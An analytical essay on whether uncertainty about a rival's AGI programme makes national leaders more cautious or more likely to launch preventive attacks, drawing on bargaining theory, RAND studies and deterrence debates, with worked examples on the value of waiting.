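# Does Doubt About a Rival's AGI Restrain Leaders or Push Them to Strike First?

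## What leaders cannot know about a rival's AGI

A national leader who hears that a rival may be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to choose a response before anyone can tell how reliable the report is. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of important tasks. Some strategists expect the first state to build it to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals. Others expect far less of it. The leader can wait for better evidence, attack the rival's programme before it is finished, or hedge, which means preparing for several outcomes at moderate cost through research, defences and intelligence work. Most writing on the subject is about the United States and China, and either could be the worried party.

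A warning that a rival is "close to AGI" could describe quite different machines, because researchers define the term differently. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) requires only that a system match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by different specialists, uses several definitions. The political scientist Sarah Kreps means a system that reasons, learns and plans on its own across many fields. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research institute, adds that it must be able to improve itself and create new applications unaided, because this ability leads enthusiasts to expect explosive growth and transformed armies soon afterwards. Miles Brundage, who works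 on AI policy, thinks the term means so many different things to people that he declines to rest his argument on it.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

In a preventive attack, a state uses force, sabotage or a cyberattack now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. In a preemptive attack, it strikes because it believes that the enemy's own attack is imminent. In *Striking First*, Mueller, Castillo, Morgan and colleagues (2006) write that a preemptive attacker expects to gain by striking first rather than second, while a preventive attacker expects to gain by fighting sooner rather than later. Their prime example of preemption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt and Syria, which they consider arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. Germany had a strong preventive motive in 1914 because its leaders thought a European war was inevitable and, overestimating Russia's industrial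 growth, believed that victory would soon be out of reach.

The German mistake suggests that preemption and prevention require different evidence. A government considering preemption has to assess forces that already exist and judge whether the enemy means to use them. For prevention, it has to forecast forces that do not exist yet, and it need only believe that the rival might attack one day. International law accepts genuine preemption as self-defence but usually not prevention, which helps explain why governments like to call their preventive wars preemptive.

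An attack on a rival's AI programme would normally be preventive, and Mueller regards prevention as the path to war most relevant to an AGI race. Prevention can still be hard to distinguish from preemption. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to remove a distant threat, but believed it had to act at once or lose the chance. Strategists say a window is closing when an attack will soon stop working or bring far greater losses.

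### Why a state that expects to decline may want to fight early

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon showed why they may fail even when neither has secrets from the other. His explanation is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot reliably promise not to use its future strength, because no higher authority can enforce the promise.

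An example with invented numbers illustrates how this works in Fearon's model. Two states divide something worth 1 each year. Each values next year's share at nine-tenths of this year's, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 percent chance from next year onwards. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner keeps everything.

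If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70 percent of a prize worth 10, minus a war cost of 1, which leaves 6. If it waits, the rising state will demand nine-tenths of the prize next year, because the remaining tenth is just enough to make the weaker side give in. Even if the rising state conceded everything this year, the declining state would get 1 now and the equivalent of 0.9 over all later years, for a total of 1.9, so it fights. Both states would prefer a permanent split of 30 to 70, which would give the rising state 3 instead of the 2 it expects from war, and the declining state 7 instead of 6. That split fails only because the rising state will have good reason to break it next year.

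Fearon's general condition for such a war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight that both states give to the next period (0.9 in the example). Whether the condition holds depends heavily on the size of the shift. If the rising state's chance went from 30 percent to only 34 percent, the declining state would do better to keep the peace.

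In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not because it expects a later invasion. It does not need to think the rival is wicked, because the problem lies in the situation and would remain even if everyone's motives were perfectly known. A rising state may sometimes gain by giving away or limiting part of its new strength, if that prevents an attack.

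Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, preemptive attacks and disputes over assets that affect future bargaining power. In each, a large, rapid shift in power can wreck a bargain both sides would prefer to war. He also used the 1930s to show that better information does not always bring peace. Britain made repeated concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, then moved towards war as it grew more confident that he was an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy.

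AGI could cause this kind of shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state nearing superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, chiefly because of the commitment problem. Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability low in absolute terms. Part of the difference between these conclusions depends on what a leader could know about a rival's AGI.

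### Four separate doubts

The declining state in Fearon's model knows when the shift in power will come, how large it will be, that it will be permanent, and that victory now would settle the dispute. A leader watching a foreign AI programme knows none of this. Evidence that resolves one of these four doubts can leave the other three unresolved, though writers often group them together as "uncertainty about AGI".

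Outsiders struggle to tell how close a laboratory is to AGI. An adversary can see and count nuclear hardware, whereas progress in AI, as Kreps points out, lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. An analyst who measures a data centre's electricity use may learn that somebody is training a large model there, but will learn little about what the model can do. Even specialists with the same public evidence disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. In one September 2025 collection, Brundage predicted that a "digital-only" form of AGI would exist by the end of 2027, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps assumed it was 15 to 30 years away.

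Even if the leader knew the date, the system's military value would still be uncertain. An AGI might, for example, find the flaws in an enemy's command networks and shut them down in the first hours of a war. Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that such a capability could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a time, but he says he does not know whether it is realistic. He is far more confident that AGI would not free its owner from the fear of nuclear retaliation. The defender can use decoys, random movement and other means of delivery, and the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation against the real target. If he is right, AGI would give a state only limited leverage over a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons, and the p₂ in his earlier model would rise much less than enthusiasts suppose.

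A lead can also be large but brief. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation of a first-mover advantage that is both "overwhelming and enduring". Whether it would endure needs separate evidence, and theft is the obvious reason for doubt. Brundage judges that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers from stealing their work, so other states would not be far behind and would mainly lack the computing power to adapt and run what they had stolen. Mueller adds that China might be content to follow quickly and put the technology to better use. He also expects that AGI would take more than a few years to spread through an economy and an army, so a lead of only months might end before it had changed much on a battlefield. A fragile lead also tempts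 its holder to attack, and Burdette and Demelash think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one.

Finally, an attack might not stop the programme. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. A missile that destroys one data centre leaves intact any copy of the model that the company keeps elsewhere, along with most of what its engineers know. Such a strike delays the programme for an unknown time, which falls far short of the permanent settlement that victory brings in Fearon's model. It also gives the victim a reason to hide and disperse whatever it rebuilds. Poor odds will not always deter an attacker, though. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI would cost very little, and a state may try one of them even if the chance of success is tiny.

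### Two opposed claims

People who accept all four doubts still disagree about how leaders will respond to them. Some claim that leaders who cannot tell how near AGI is, or what it would be worth, will put off a costly and irreversible attack and hedge while they look for better evidence. Others claim that the same doubt will lead them to treat a small chance of a rival's decisive advantage as a certainty and strike while they still can. The second response is known as the one-percent doctrine, a term from the years around the Iraq war for the rule, attributed to the American vice-president Dick Cheney, that a one percent chance of catastrophe should be treated as a certainty.

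In RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a notice of his 2025 study of the subject, Mueller writes that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action "especially powerful" but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are more certain. In a passage that appears in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they predict that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" and will not wait for a rival to turn superintelligence against them. They base this prediction on the size of the danger, and it does not cover how leaders would behave if they doubted that the danger was real, which is the case in dispute.

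Earlier decisions about uncertain weapons and technologies offer the nearest evidence. The United States faced one over Iraq in 2003 and another over China's first atomic bomb in 1963 and 1964. The Soviet Union had to respond to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against missiles. Israel and the United States disagreed about a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Iran's nuclear programme put the choice to both of them again in 2025 and 2026. Comparing such different episodes requires the same five questions each time:

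1. What did the leaders not know? The answer should separate the probability of a threat from the confidence level, which is an intelligence agency's statement of how well its evidence supports a judgement.
2. What did they fear? A leader who chooses by the gravest possible outcome, and gives little weight to its probability, is engaged in worst-case reasoning.
3. What would waiting have cost? Delay can bring better evidence before an irreversible act, and that gain is the value of waiting. Delay can also close the window. Even a quiet wait has a price, since Powell shows that a state may prefer war to paying for deterrence for ever.
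4. What would attacking have cost? The bill includes retaliation, a wider war and diplomatic damage, and it grows if the attack fails to end the programme.
5. What did the leaders do, and why? The reasons they gave in private at the time deserve more weight than the ones they offered afterwards.

The historical record covers wars better than decisions not to attack. Wars produce official inquiries, memoirs and captured archives. A decision not to attack may produce one memorandum that stays secret for decades, or nothing at all if officials drop the idea in conversation. This imbalance can make preventive attacks look more common than they are. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor started from a list of wars. *Striking First* instead looks at one country's behaviour over time and finds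 nearly the opposite. In the 60 years before the invasion of Iraq, the United States used force on a large scale to remove a future threat only once, in Grenada in 1983, although it had quietly considered striking first at other times.

The documented cases of restraint are also unusual. They tend to involve officials who came close enough to attacking to write plans and argue over them, so they probably overstate how strongly doubt tempts the average leader to attack. Secrecy can distort the record the other way, because a government that appears to have waited may have carried out sabotage that nobody traced to it. Counting these five cases therefore cannot show how often doubt restrains leaders, though the cases are better evidence of which considerations influenced the decision-makers.

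## What analysts expect doubt about AGI to do

No government has openly had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI programme, so analysts predict what leaders would do from theories of war, nuclear history and assumptions about what leaders believe. Their predictions differ widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, places Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) at the high extreme of views on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and Demelash at the low extreme.

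### Four beliefs behind an attack

Burdette and Demelash use four variables to judge how strongly leaders will be tempted to attack preventively: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well the available kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by using them, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Clark (2025) quotes these variables in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

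Burdette and Demelash consider leaders most likely to attack when they think AGI will make economies grow explosively and bring a decisive advantage in war. The danger rises further if leaders expect this to happen quickly and think that the first state to get there will stay ahead. Clark points out that states may feel they have time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies. Leaders also have to believe that force would halt their state's decline and that this would justify the losses. Even leaders who expect no invasion may think it inevitable that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, which is the poor peace that the declining state fears in Fearon's model.

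An attack looks attractive only to leaders who hold several beliefs at once, and doubt can weaken each of them. Suppose a president thinks each of four statements has a 50 percent chance of being true: AGI will give its owner a decisive advantage, the rival would use that advantage against the president's country, an attack would stop the programme, and the attacker could withstand the consequences. If the statements are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 6 percent. A president who followed the one-percent doctrine would treat the first two as certain, since there is a 25 percent chance that both are true. But the president would still see only a 25 percent chance that an attack would work with bearable consequences, because the doctrine applies to threats and gives no guidance on whether an attack will succeed.

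In the later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND researchers still find an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI has much less to doubt. It knows that the technology works, has some idea of its military value, and may be able to use it in the attack. A state trying to stop the first AGI has to act while all of this is guesswork. If so, doubt restrains leaders mainly before anyone has AGI.

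### The limits of intelligence and speed in war

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, challenges the belief in a large shift. He does not estimate how likely AGI is, but supposes that a country has built it and asks what that country would gain on a battlefield from better and faster decisions.

Weisiger argues that better decisions would give an AGI only a limited advantage in war, because enemies avoid being predictable. When both sides vary their behaviour, no plan wins every time, and even a perfect intelligence would lose some battles. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about the direction of the main attack. If French and British generals had understood sooner and moved troops to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the German army.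 An AGI might have found the best gamble available, but it could still have lost. Weisiger also expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could look for, since the AI of 2025 combined impressive problem-solving with basic failures of reasoning.

He thinks AGI could most plausibly outdo people in cyberwar, but even there, fighting better would not necessarily leave the enemy defenceless. Russia had the skill and a strong incentive to cripple Ukraine through its computer networks, but failed. No AGI would have a reliable way into a system physically disconnected from outside networks.

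The advantage of speed has other limits. An AGI might direct swarms of drones faster than any human staff could, but in Ukraine each side has countered the other's drones with jamming equipment and netting. Whatever gives one army an advantage becomes the other's main target, so the army with AGI would have to replace its machines constantly, and its factories would limit what the AGI could achieve. AI well short of AGI would also provide many of the benefits of speed, so an advanced army that already had them would be less far behind an army with AGI, although the gap with a backward army would grow.

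Even a decisive victory may not bring political control. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger adds that advanced AI could make well-supplied defensive positions harder to attack, which would leave a weaker state with less to fear. He agrees with Fearon that nuclear weapons would still protect the core interests of states that have them.

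This evidence comes from wars in which people invented the countermeasures and had time to do so. Some researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better successors at an accelerating rate, and a defender might then have no time to adapt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think Fearon dismisses this possibility too easily. He asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. They answer that a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They are right, but this gives no reason to expect a disarming strike to succeed. They compare such speculation to gorillas pondering how human beings might defeat them. Leaders who consult both camps will hear a detailed argument that the effects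 would be modest, but will have no way to rule out enormous ones.

### Why a state that is behind might follow instead

The state that expects to lose the race has the clearest motive to prevent its rival's success. But even that state could hold back if it is content to follow quickly, as Mueller remarks China might be. A fast follower lets the leader pay for the failed experiments, then copies, steals or rebuilds what worked. Attacking would undermine that plan by wrecking the laboratories it hopes to learn from and giving their owners a reason to guard everything more closely.

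The plan makes sense only if knowledge leaks or is easy to rediscover, the follower has enough computing power to use it, and the leader cannot use the interval to shut the follower out. A government that doubts any of these has less reason to wait. American export controls on advanced chips directly affect how much computing power China can get. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened those controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. Looser controls also make it more realistic for China to catch up, which makes an attack less attractive to it.

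A leading state that expects its rival to catch up soon may be tempted to attack while it is still ahead. The prospect of catching up quickly could therefore calm the follower but alarm the leader. The leader's alarm depends partly on whether it thinks a few months of monopoly are worth fighting for, and on Weisiger's account they would not be worth much.

### What leaders believe

Weisiger writes that preventive war should be unlikely "to the extent that policymakers share these conclusions". Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also argues that belief matters, because the fear that a rival was about to achieve a disarming strike with AGI could cause a war even if such a strike were a technical fantasy. Clark thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will transform everything.

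There is little good evidence of what leaders believe about AGI. In March 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND had told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a first cyberattack so effective that the enemy could not launch one in return. Mitre presented this only as a possibility, but a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, asserts that many leaders expect AGI to be militarily decisive. As support, it cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His opinion may well reach presidents and ministers, but it does not show what they think.

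Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no concrete experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's language models will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). If the doubters are wrong, China may spend the decisive years on other designs. Such disbelief keeps the peace while it lasts, but one striking demonstration could quickly end it, and by then the rival would already be far ahead.

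Weisiger's argument explains why leaders who disbelieve in decisive AGI would not attack, but it does not cover leaders who are undecided. Their restraint has to come from doubts about the attack. Rendall and colleagues give a reason for restraint that does not depend on scepticism about AGI, which is that the two countries leading AI development both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop an activity that looks harmless. They add that a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if it became evident that the other side's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

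At least where an attack would mean open war, restraint depends less on scepticism than Weisiger's wording implies, because even leaders who fully believe in AGI can fear retaliation. They fear it less when considering covert sabotage, since they may hope to deny responsibility.

### The ambiguous years before AGI

Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that doubt can push states to strike first instead of restraining them. She sees the greatest danger in a "pre-AGI zone", the years when nobody can tell what rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them. She starts from the security dilemma, a term from the political scientist Robert Jervis's work for situations in which a state's measures for its own safety make other states feel less safe. If two governments cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, Kreps argues, they assume the worst, and each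 expands its capabilities in response to the other. Both come to fear that waiting will leave them facing a stronger enemy, and striking sooner can then become rational.

AI makes the problem worse because companies lead much of the work. A firm that rushes ahead for commercial reasons might look from abroad like a government preparing for something. Patell and Guest cite research showing that this has already happened. After DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power.

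Kreps's historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba and to several near misses. The example is stronger evidence for her claim that ambiguity produces crises than for the claim that it produces preventive attacks. Neither superpower attacked the other's nuclear programme in those years, although each had reason to fear how it would develop.

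Doubt can also lead to war without worst-case reasoning. Rendall and colleagues observe that two governments can look at the same AI programmes and reach opposite conclusions about who is stronger. Both might then enter a war believing they had a good chance of winning. One might not know, for instance, that the other had already broken into its computer systems. Warning these leaders against the one-percent doctrine would not help, because their mistake is optimism.

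### Whether speed and openness would help

Because Kreps blames ambiguity, she argues that fast, visible progress towards AGI would be safer than slow, secret progress. Visible here means that governments and rival companies could follow published test results, the scale of training and similar signs, while the code stayed private. She also hopes that AGI itself would reduce misunderstanding. A government could use it to forecast how an adversary would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would hurt its own economy. Rivals whose forecasts agreed would then have a firm basis for negotiation.

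The recommendation to move quickly conflicts with most of the theory of preventive war. In Fearon's model, bargains fail because of the change in power between one period and the next. Progress that takes two years instead of ten shortens the ambiguous period but makes the change in each period much larger, and Burdette and Demelash count expected rapid change among the conditions that raise the odds of an attack. Brundage objects because he thinks the pace of competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that international crises become more likely as events move too fast for the people managing them. The forecasting benefits would also come largely too late, since AGI cannot help anyone during the years before it exists, though weaker systems might help somewhat.

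Openness has more in its favor, and Kreps addresses the main objection to it. She describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. If one state reveals its progress and the other conceals its own, the open state may lose its advantage. Democracies might still publish test results to signal restraint or build alliances, but authoritarian governments, and any state betting on a temporary lead, would be more likely to resist. Kreps proposes small steps that others can check, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, so that each state would risk little if the other cheated.

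Small steps could work for a data centre's size and energy use, which are hard to hide anyway. They would miss the advance rivals fear most if it came from a better training method that needed no extra electricity.

Fear of attack gives states a reason for concealment that Kreps's dilemma leaves out. Mueller, writing in the same volume, lists hiding AGI facilities, hardening them and making them easier to repair as ways to convince an enemy that an attack would fail. Publishing the location and amount of a country's computing power helps an attacker choose targets, so a state will want to be less open the more seriously it takes the threat of sabotage.

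A government that has held back because it was unsure might also learn from disclosure that its rival is close to AGI, well ahead and hard to catch. As Powell's account of Britain in the 1930s showed, better information sometimes moves a state towards war. Openness about progress therefore needs to come with either evidence that the lead is small or a reason to trust the leader.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggest a more limited form of openness. They doubt that governments can verify limits on AI, because its civilian and military uses are often identical and inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. This would address the confusion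 between civilian and military work that worries Kreps without revealing who is ahead, but it would help less with a rival that fears a civilian laboratory's general-purpose model.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, accepts that states will be tempted to attack and proposes using that temptation as a deterrent. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper considers such sabotage relatively easy and argues that if every government knows this, none will make the bid.

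*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an AI Frontiers article defending the idea, predicts that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger their survival. It recommends measures to turn this impulse into stable deterrence. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation because they think organising the threat would make attacks more common.

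Doubt causes more trouble for this scheme than for the nuclear deterrence it is modelled on. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, and retaliation follows it. Sabotage has to come before the harm, so the saboteur must recognise an "aggressive bid" while it still looks like a large commercial training run. Governments that react to weak signs will attack ordinary projects, but they may act too late if they wait for strong evidence.

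The LessWrong post *towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that rivals have reason to strike before AI becomes decisive, because people will probably recognise that moment only in hindsight. One weakness in this argument is that a government that cannot recognise the moment also cannot know whether it has already passed. Attacking a country that already had a decisive weapon could be the worst mistake available, so the uncertainty encourages an early strike only while leaders feel fairly sure that the moment is still ahead.

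Hendrycks and colleagues may disagree with Burdette and Demelash less than it seems, because they consider different acts. A president who gives AGI a small chance of being decisive would probably refuse to go to war over it. The same president might approve a secret operation to corrupt a rival's training data, since sabotage risks much less than war and so requires much less certainty. Both forecasts could then come true, with frequent sabotage and no war.

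However, the sabotage may not stay small. Mueller points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may remain covert. The victim may then not know whom to punish, which weakens the deterrent threat of retaliation. A victim that guesses wrongly could start a conflict with an innocent country. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack as a way to control AI and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

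### Doubt about size and doubt about timing

Mueller's study for RAND allows for both attack and caution in response to uncertainty. Mueller thinks leaders may be cautious when they are unclear about the "magnitude and proximity of the danger". But uncertainty about magnitude can have a different effect from uncertainty about proximity, which helps explain why analysts can predict either response.

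Doubt about when AGI will arrive can push a leader to attack early, while doubt about how much it will matter in war can give a leader reason to wait. A leader who is sure that AGI would be decisive, but cannot tell whether it is one year away or ten, has no safe date to wait for, because any month might be the last in which an attack would work. A leader who expects AGI in about five years, but does not know its military value, can spend most of that time watching how weaker systems perform in armies and economies, as long as an attack remains possible towards the end. Formal models of the value of waiting define these conditions precisely.

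Leaders will usually be unsure both when a rival's AGI will arrive and how much military advantage it would bring. Their behaviour may then depend on which question their advisers focus on. Advisers who mostly present forecasts of arrival dates take AGI's importance for granted and draw attention to the shrinking time left to act. Briefings on what AGI could do against submarines, air defences or a dispersed army instead raise the doubts that Weisiger and Fearon emphasise.

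### Preparing for the worst without attacking

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that nobody can know how AI will develop or how it will change national security, and that officials should debate competing strategies "with humility and caution". This advice is quite different from the one-percent doctrine, despite the paper's title. The paper also says that American policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take and had to improvise.

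A government that plans for a bad outcome keeps more options than one that treats it as certain. Officials can leave a plan unused, revise it when evidence arrives, or hold several plans for incompatible futures at once, but they can't undo an attack if they learn more later. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman recommend the same flexibility in a 2026 article summarised by UDLAP, a Mexican university. They say policymakers should choose a most likely scenario and then test each policy against more dangerous ones.

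Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is one example of such preparation. Under it, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing, AI-enabled forces. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it. For the case in which AGI requires enormous computing power, Burdette and Demelash similarly recommend dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare ones, so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

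These measures suit a government that is unsure how powerful AGI will be. They reduce what an enemy gains by attacking if AGI proves powerful, and even if AGI disappoints, they leave the country with data centres and power supplies that can survive an attack. In terms of the four variables, resilience makes prevention less effective and increases the resources it requires, whatever the enemy believes about AGI.

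Resilience also has drawbacks. Kreps's security dilemma applies to this kind of hedging too, since a rival may read new defences as preparation for an attack from behind them. Defences also take years to build, and a rival considering sabotage could decide to strike before its targets become much harder to hit. Finally, resilience protects AGI but leaves others uncertain about what its owner intends to do with it.

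### Reassuring a rival who is unsure

Patell and Guest take up that last problem, asking how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. An adversary would be very hard to convince if it were certain that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that Washington would want to use it to destroy other countries' independence. Most real adversaries will be unsure on all three points, so the United States only has to reassure them enough that they don't attack. If they also expect to catch up eventually, the reassurance only has to last until they do.

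Here doubt helps keep the peace without making anyone sceptical about AGI. A rival who thinks the danger is merely possible may accept a modest promise that could not reassure a frightened, fully convinced one.

Even modest promises are difficult because a country's conduct today reveals little about how it would behave with overwhelming strength. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Penalties can also become ineffective, since a sum that would hurt the United States now could be trivial after an AI-driven boom. A public pledge would have little credibility by itself, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it.

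The type shift problem is that a government's intentions may change. Officials leave office, and those who remain may change their minds once domination becomes possible. No government has ever held such power, so adversaries may assume by default that the United States is ambitious. Doubt about American intentions would then strengthen the fear that a promise not to dominate is meant to calm.

Patell and Guest therefore look beyond promises to "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten other countries' survival. They also discuss writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern AI systems, and using hardware to keep AI from acquiring certain capabilities. They concede that in the hardest case, where American success is certain, a credible commitment would require both a major policy effort and technical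 breakthroughs. Reassurance is easiest while adversaries remain unsure that the United States will succeed, and it becomes harder with each convincing advance in AI.

### More than one catastrophe

Rendall and colleagues accept one step of worst-case reasoning. They argue that it would be foolish to ignore warnings that advanced AI may endanger human survival, even for someone who thinks the warnings are probably unfounded, because the loss could be so great. Cheney's rule also starts from a small probability of an immense loss. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States should put safety first, both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race.

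Rendall and colleagues reach this conclusion because they consider the dangers of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI together. A leader who concentrates on avoiding defeat in the race may make the other two more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of this, and expect that officials afraid of falling behind could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the race is as real as American leaders suppose. They find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and suggest that parts of the technology industry may be exaggerating the threat for their own benefit.

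The one-percent doctrine is seriously difficult to apply when several catastrophes are possible. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme could have far more than a one percent chance of leading to nuclear war. Leaders who applied the doctrine consistently would have to treat that war as certain too, and would then need some way to weigh one catastrophe against the other.

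## When waiting is the better choice: the arithmetic

A common way to compare catastrophes is to multiply each loss by its probability and choose the action with the smallest total. Suppose a leader thinks a rival's AGI programme has a probability p of causing a disaster with a loss of L. An attack causes a loss of C whether or not the programme is dangerous. If the programme is dangerous, the attack prevents the disaster with probability s. A leader who never attacks loses p × L on average, while one who attacks now loses C + p × (1 − s) × L. Attacking now therefore beats never attacking when p × s × L > C, which means that the attack prevents a larger loss on average than it causes.

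### Attack now, never or later

In an invented example, a disaster has a 30 percent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100. An attack has an 80 percent chance of preventing it but would itself cause a loss of 20. The attack prevents an average loss of 24, so it is slightly better than doing nothing.

The leader could also wait for conclusive evidence and attack only if the programme proves dangerous. Delay gives the rival time to hide and harden its laboratories, so suppose the late attack works only 60 percent of the time.

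| Choice | Loss if the programme is harmless (70%) | Loss if it is dangerous (30%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Attack now | 20 | 40 | 26 |
| Wait for proof, then attack | 0 | 60 | 18 |

Waiting is better here because the leader avoids attacking a harmless programme. On average, this reduces the leader's losses by 14, while the late attack's lower chance of success increases them by only 6, so the value of waiting, compared with attacking now, is 8. In general, waiting is better than attacking now when (1 − p) × C > p × (s − s′) × L, where s′ is the late attack's chance of success.

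A closing window means s′, the late attack's chance of success, is falling. In the example, waiting stays better until s′ drops below one third. If the leader expects it to fall to 10 percent, a late attack would not be worth making even against a proven danger, because it would cost 20 to prevent an average loss of 10. Waiting would then be the same as never attacking, and the leader would do better to attack now.

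The options advisers present to a leader can matter as much as the intelligence. A president who compares only an immediate attack with permanent inaction should attack once the chance of disaster passes 25 percent. If the president can also wait for proof, and a late attack would work 60 percent of the time, the chance has to pass 50 percent to justify attacking immediately. When the chance is between those two figures, advisers who don't mention waiting could lead the president into an unnecessary war.

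Hedging makes waiting even more attractive. If the leader spends 2 on defences that reduce the possible loss from 100 to 70, the average loss from waiting falls from 18 to 16.4. The average loss from attacking now rises slightly, to 26.2, because an attack leaves less danger for the defences to reduce.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, recounts the standard economic theory of business investment, in which waiting becomes more valuable as a mistake becomes more costly. Competition can reduce that value, since a firm that waits may come second. But Tan also cites work by Weeds in which enough uncertainty leads rival firms to delay together.

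### When the evidence may be wrong

Leaders rarely get conclusive evidence about a foreign weapons programme, and even less often about software. They may therefore attack a harmless programme after a false alarm, or fail to stop a dangerous one because they had no warning. Suppose intelligence agencies would detect 80 percent of dangerous programmes in time but would also raise the alarm over 10 percent of harmless ones. Missed warnings would then add 2.4 to the average loss from waiting and false alarms would add 1.4, bringing it to 21.8. That is still lower than the average loss of 26 from attacking now.

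The agencies would have to be very poor to reverse this result. With no false alarms, they would have to miss two thirds of dangerous programmes before an immediate attack became the better choice. If they also raised false alarms, a lower miss rate would be enough. For example, if they missed 40 percent of dangerous programmes and wrongly accused 30 percent of harmless ones, the loss from waiting would be 27, and an immediate attack would be better. But an immediate attack hits a harmless programme 70 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a leader who waits for the better agencies' warning.

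In this calculation, doubt about when AGI will arrive makes missed warnings more likely, while doubt about its military value mostly affects p.

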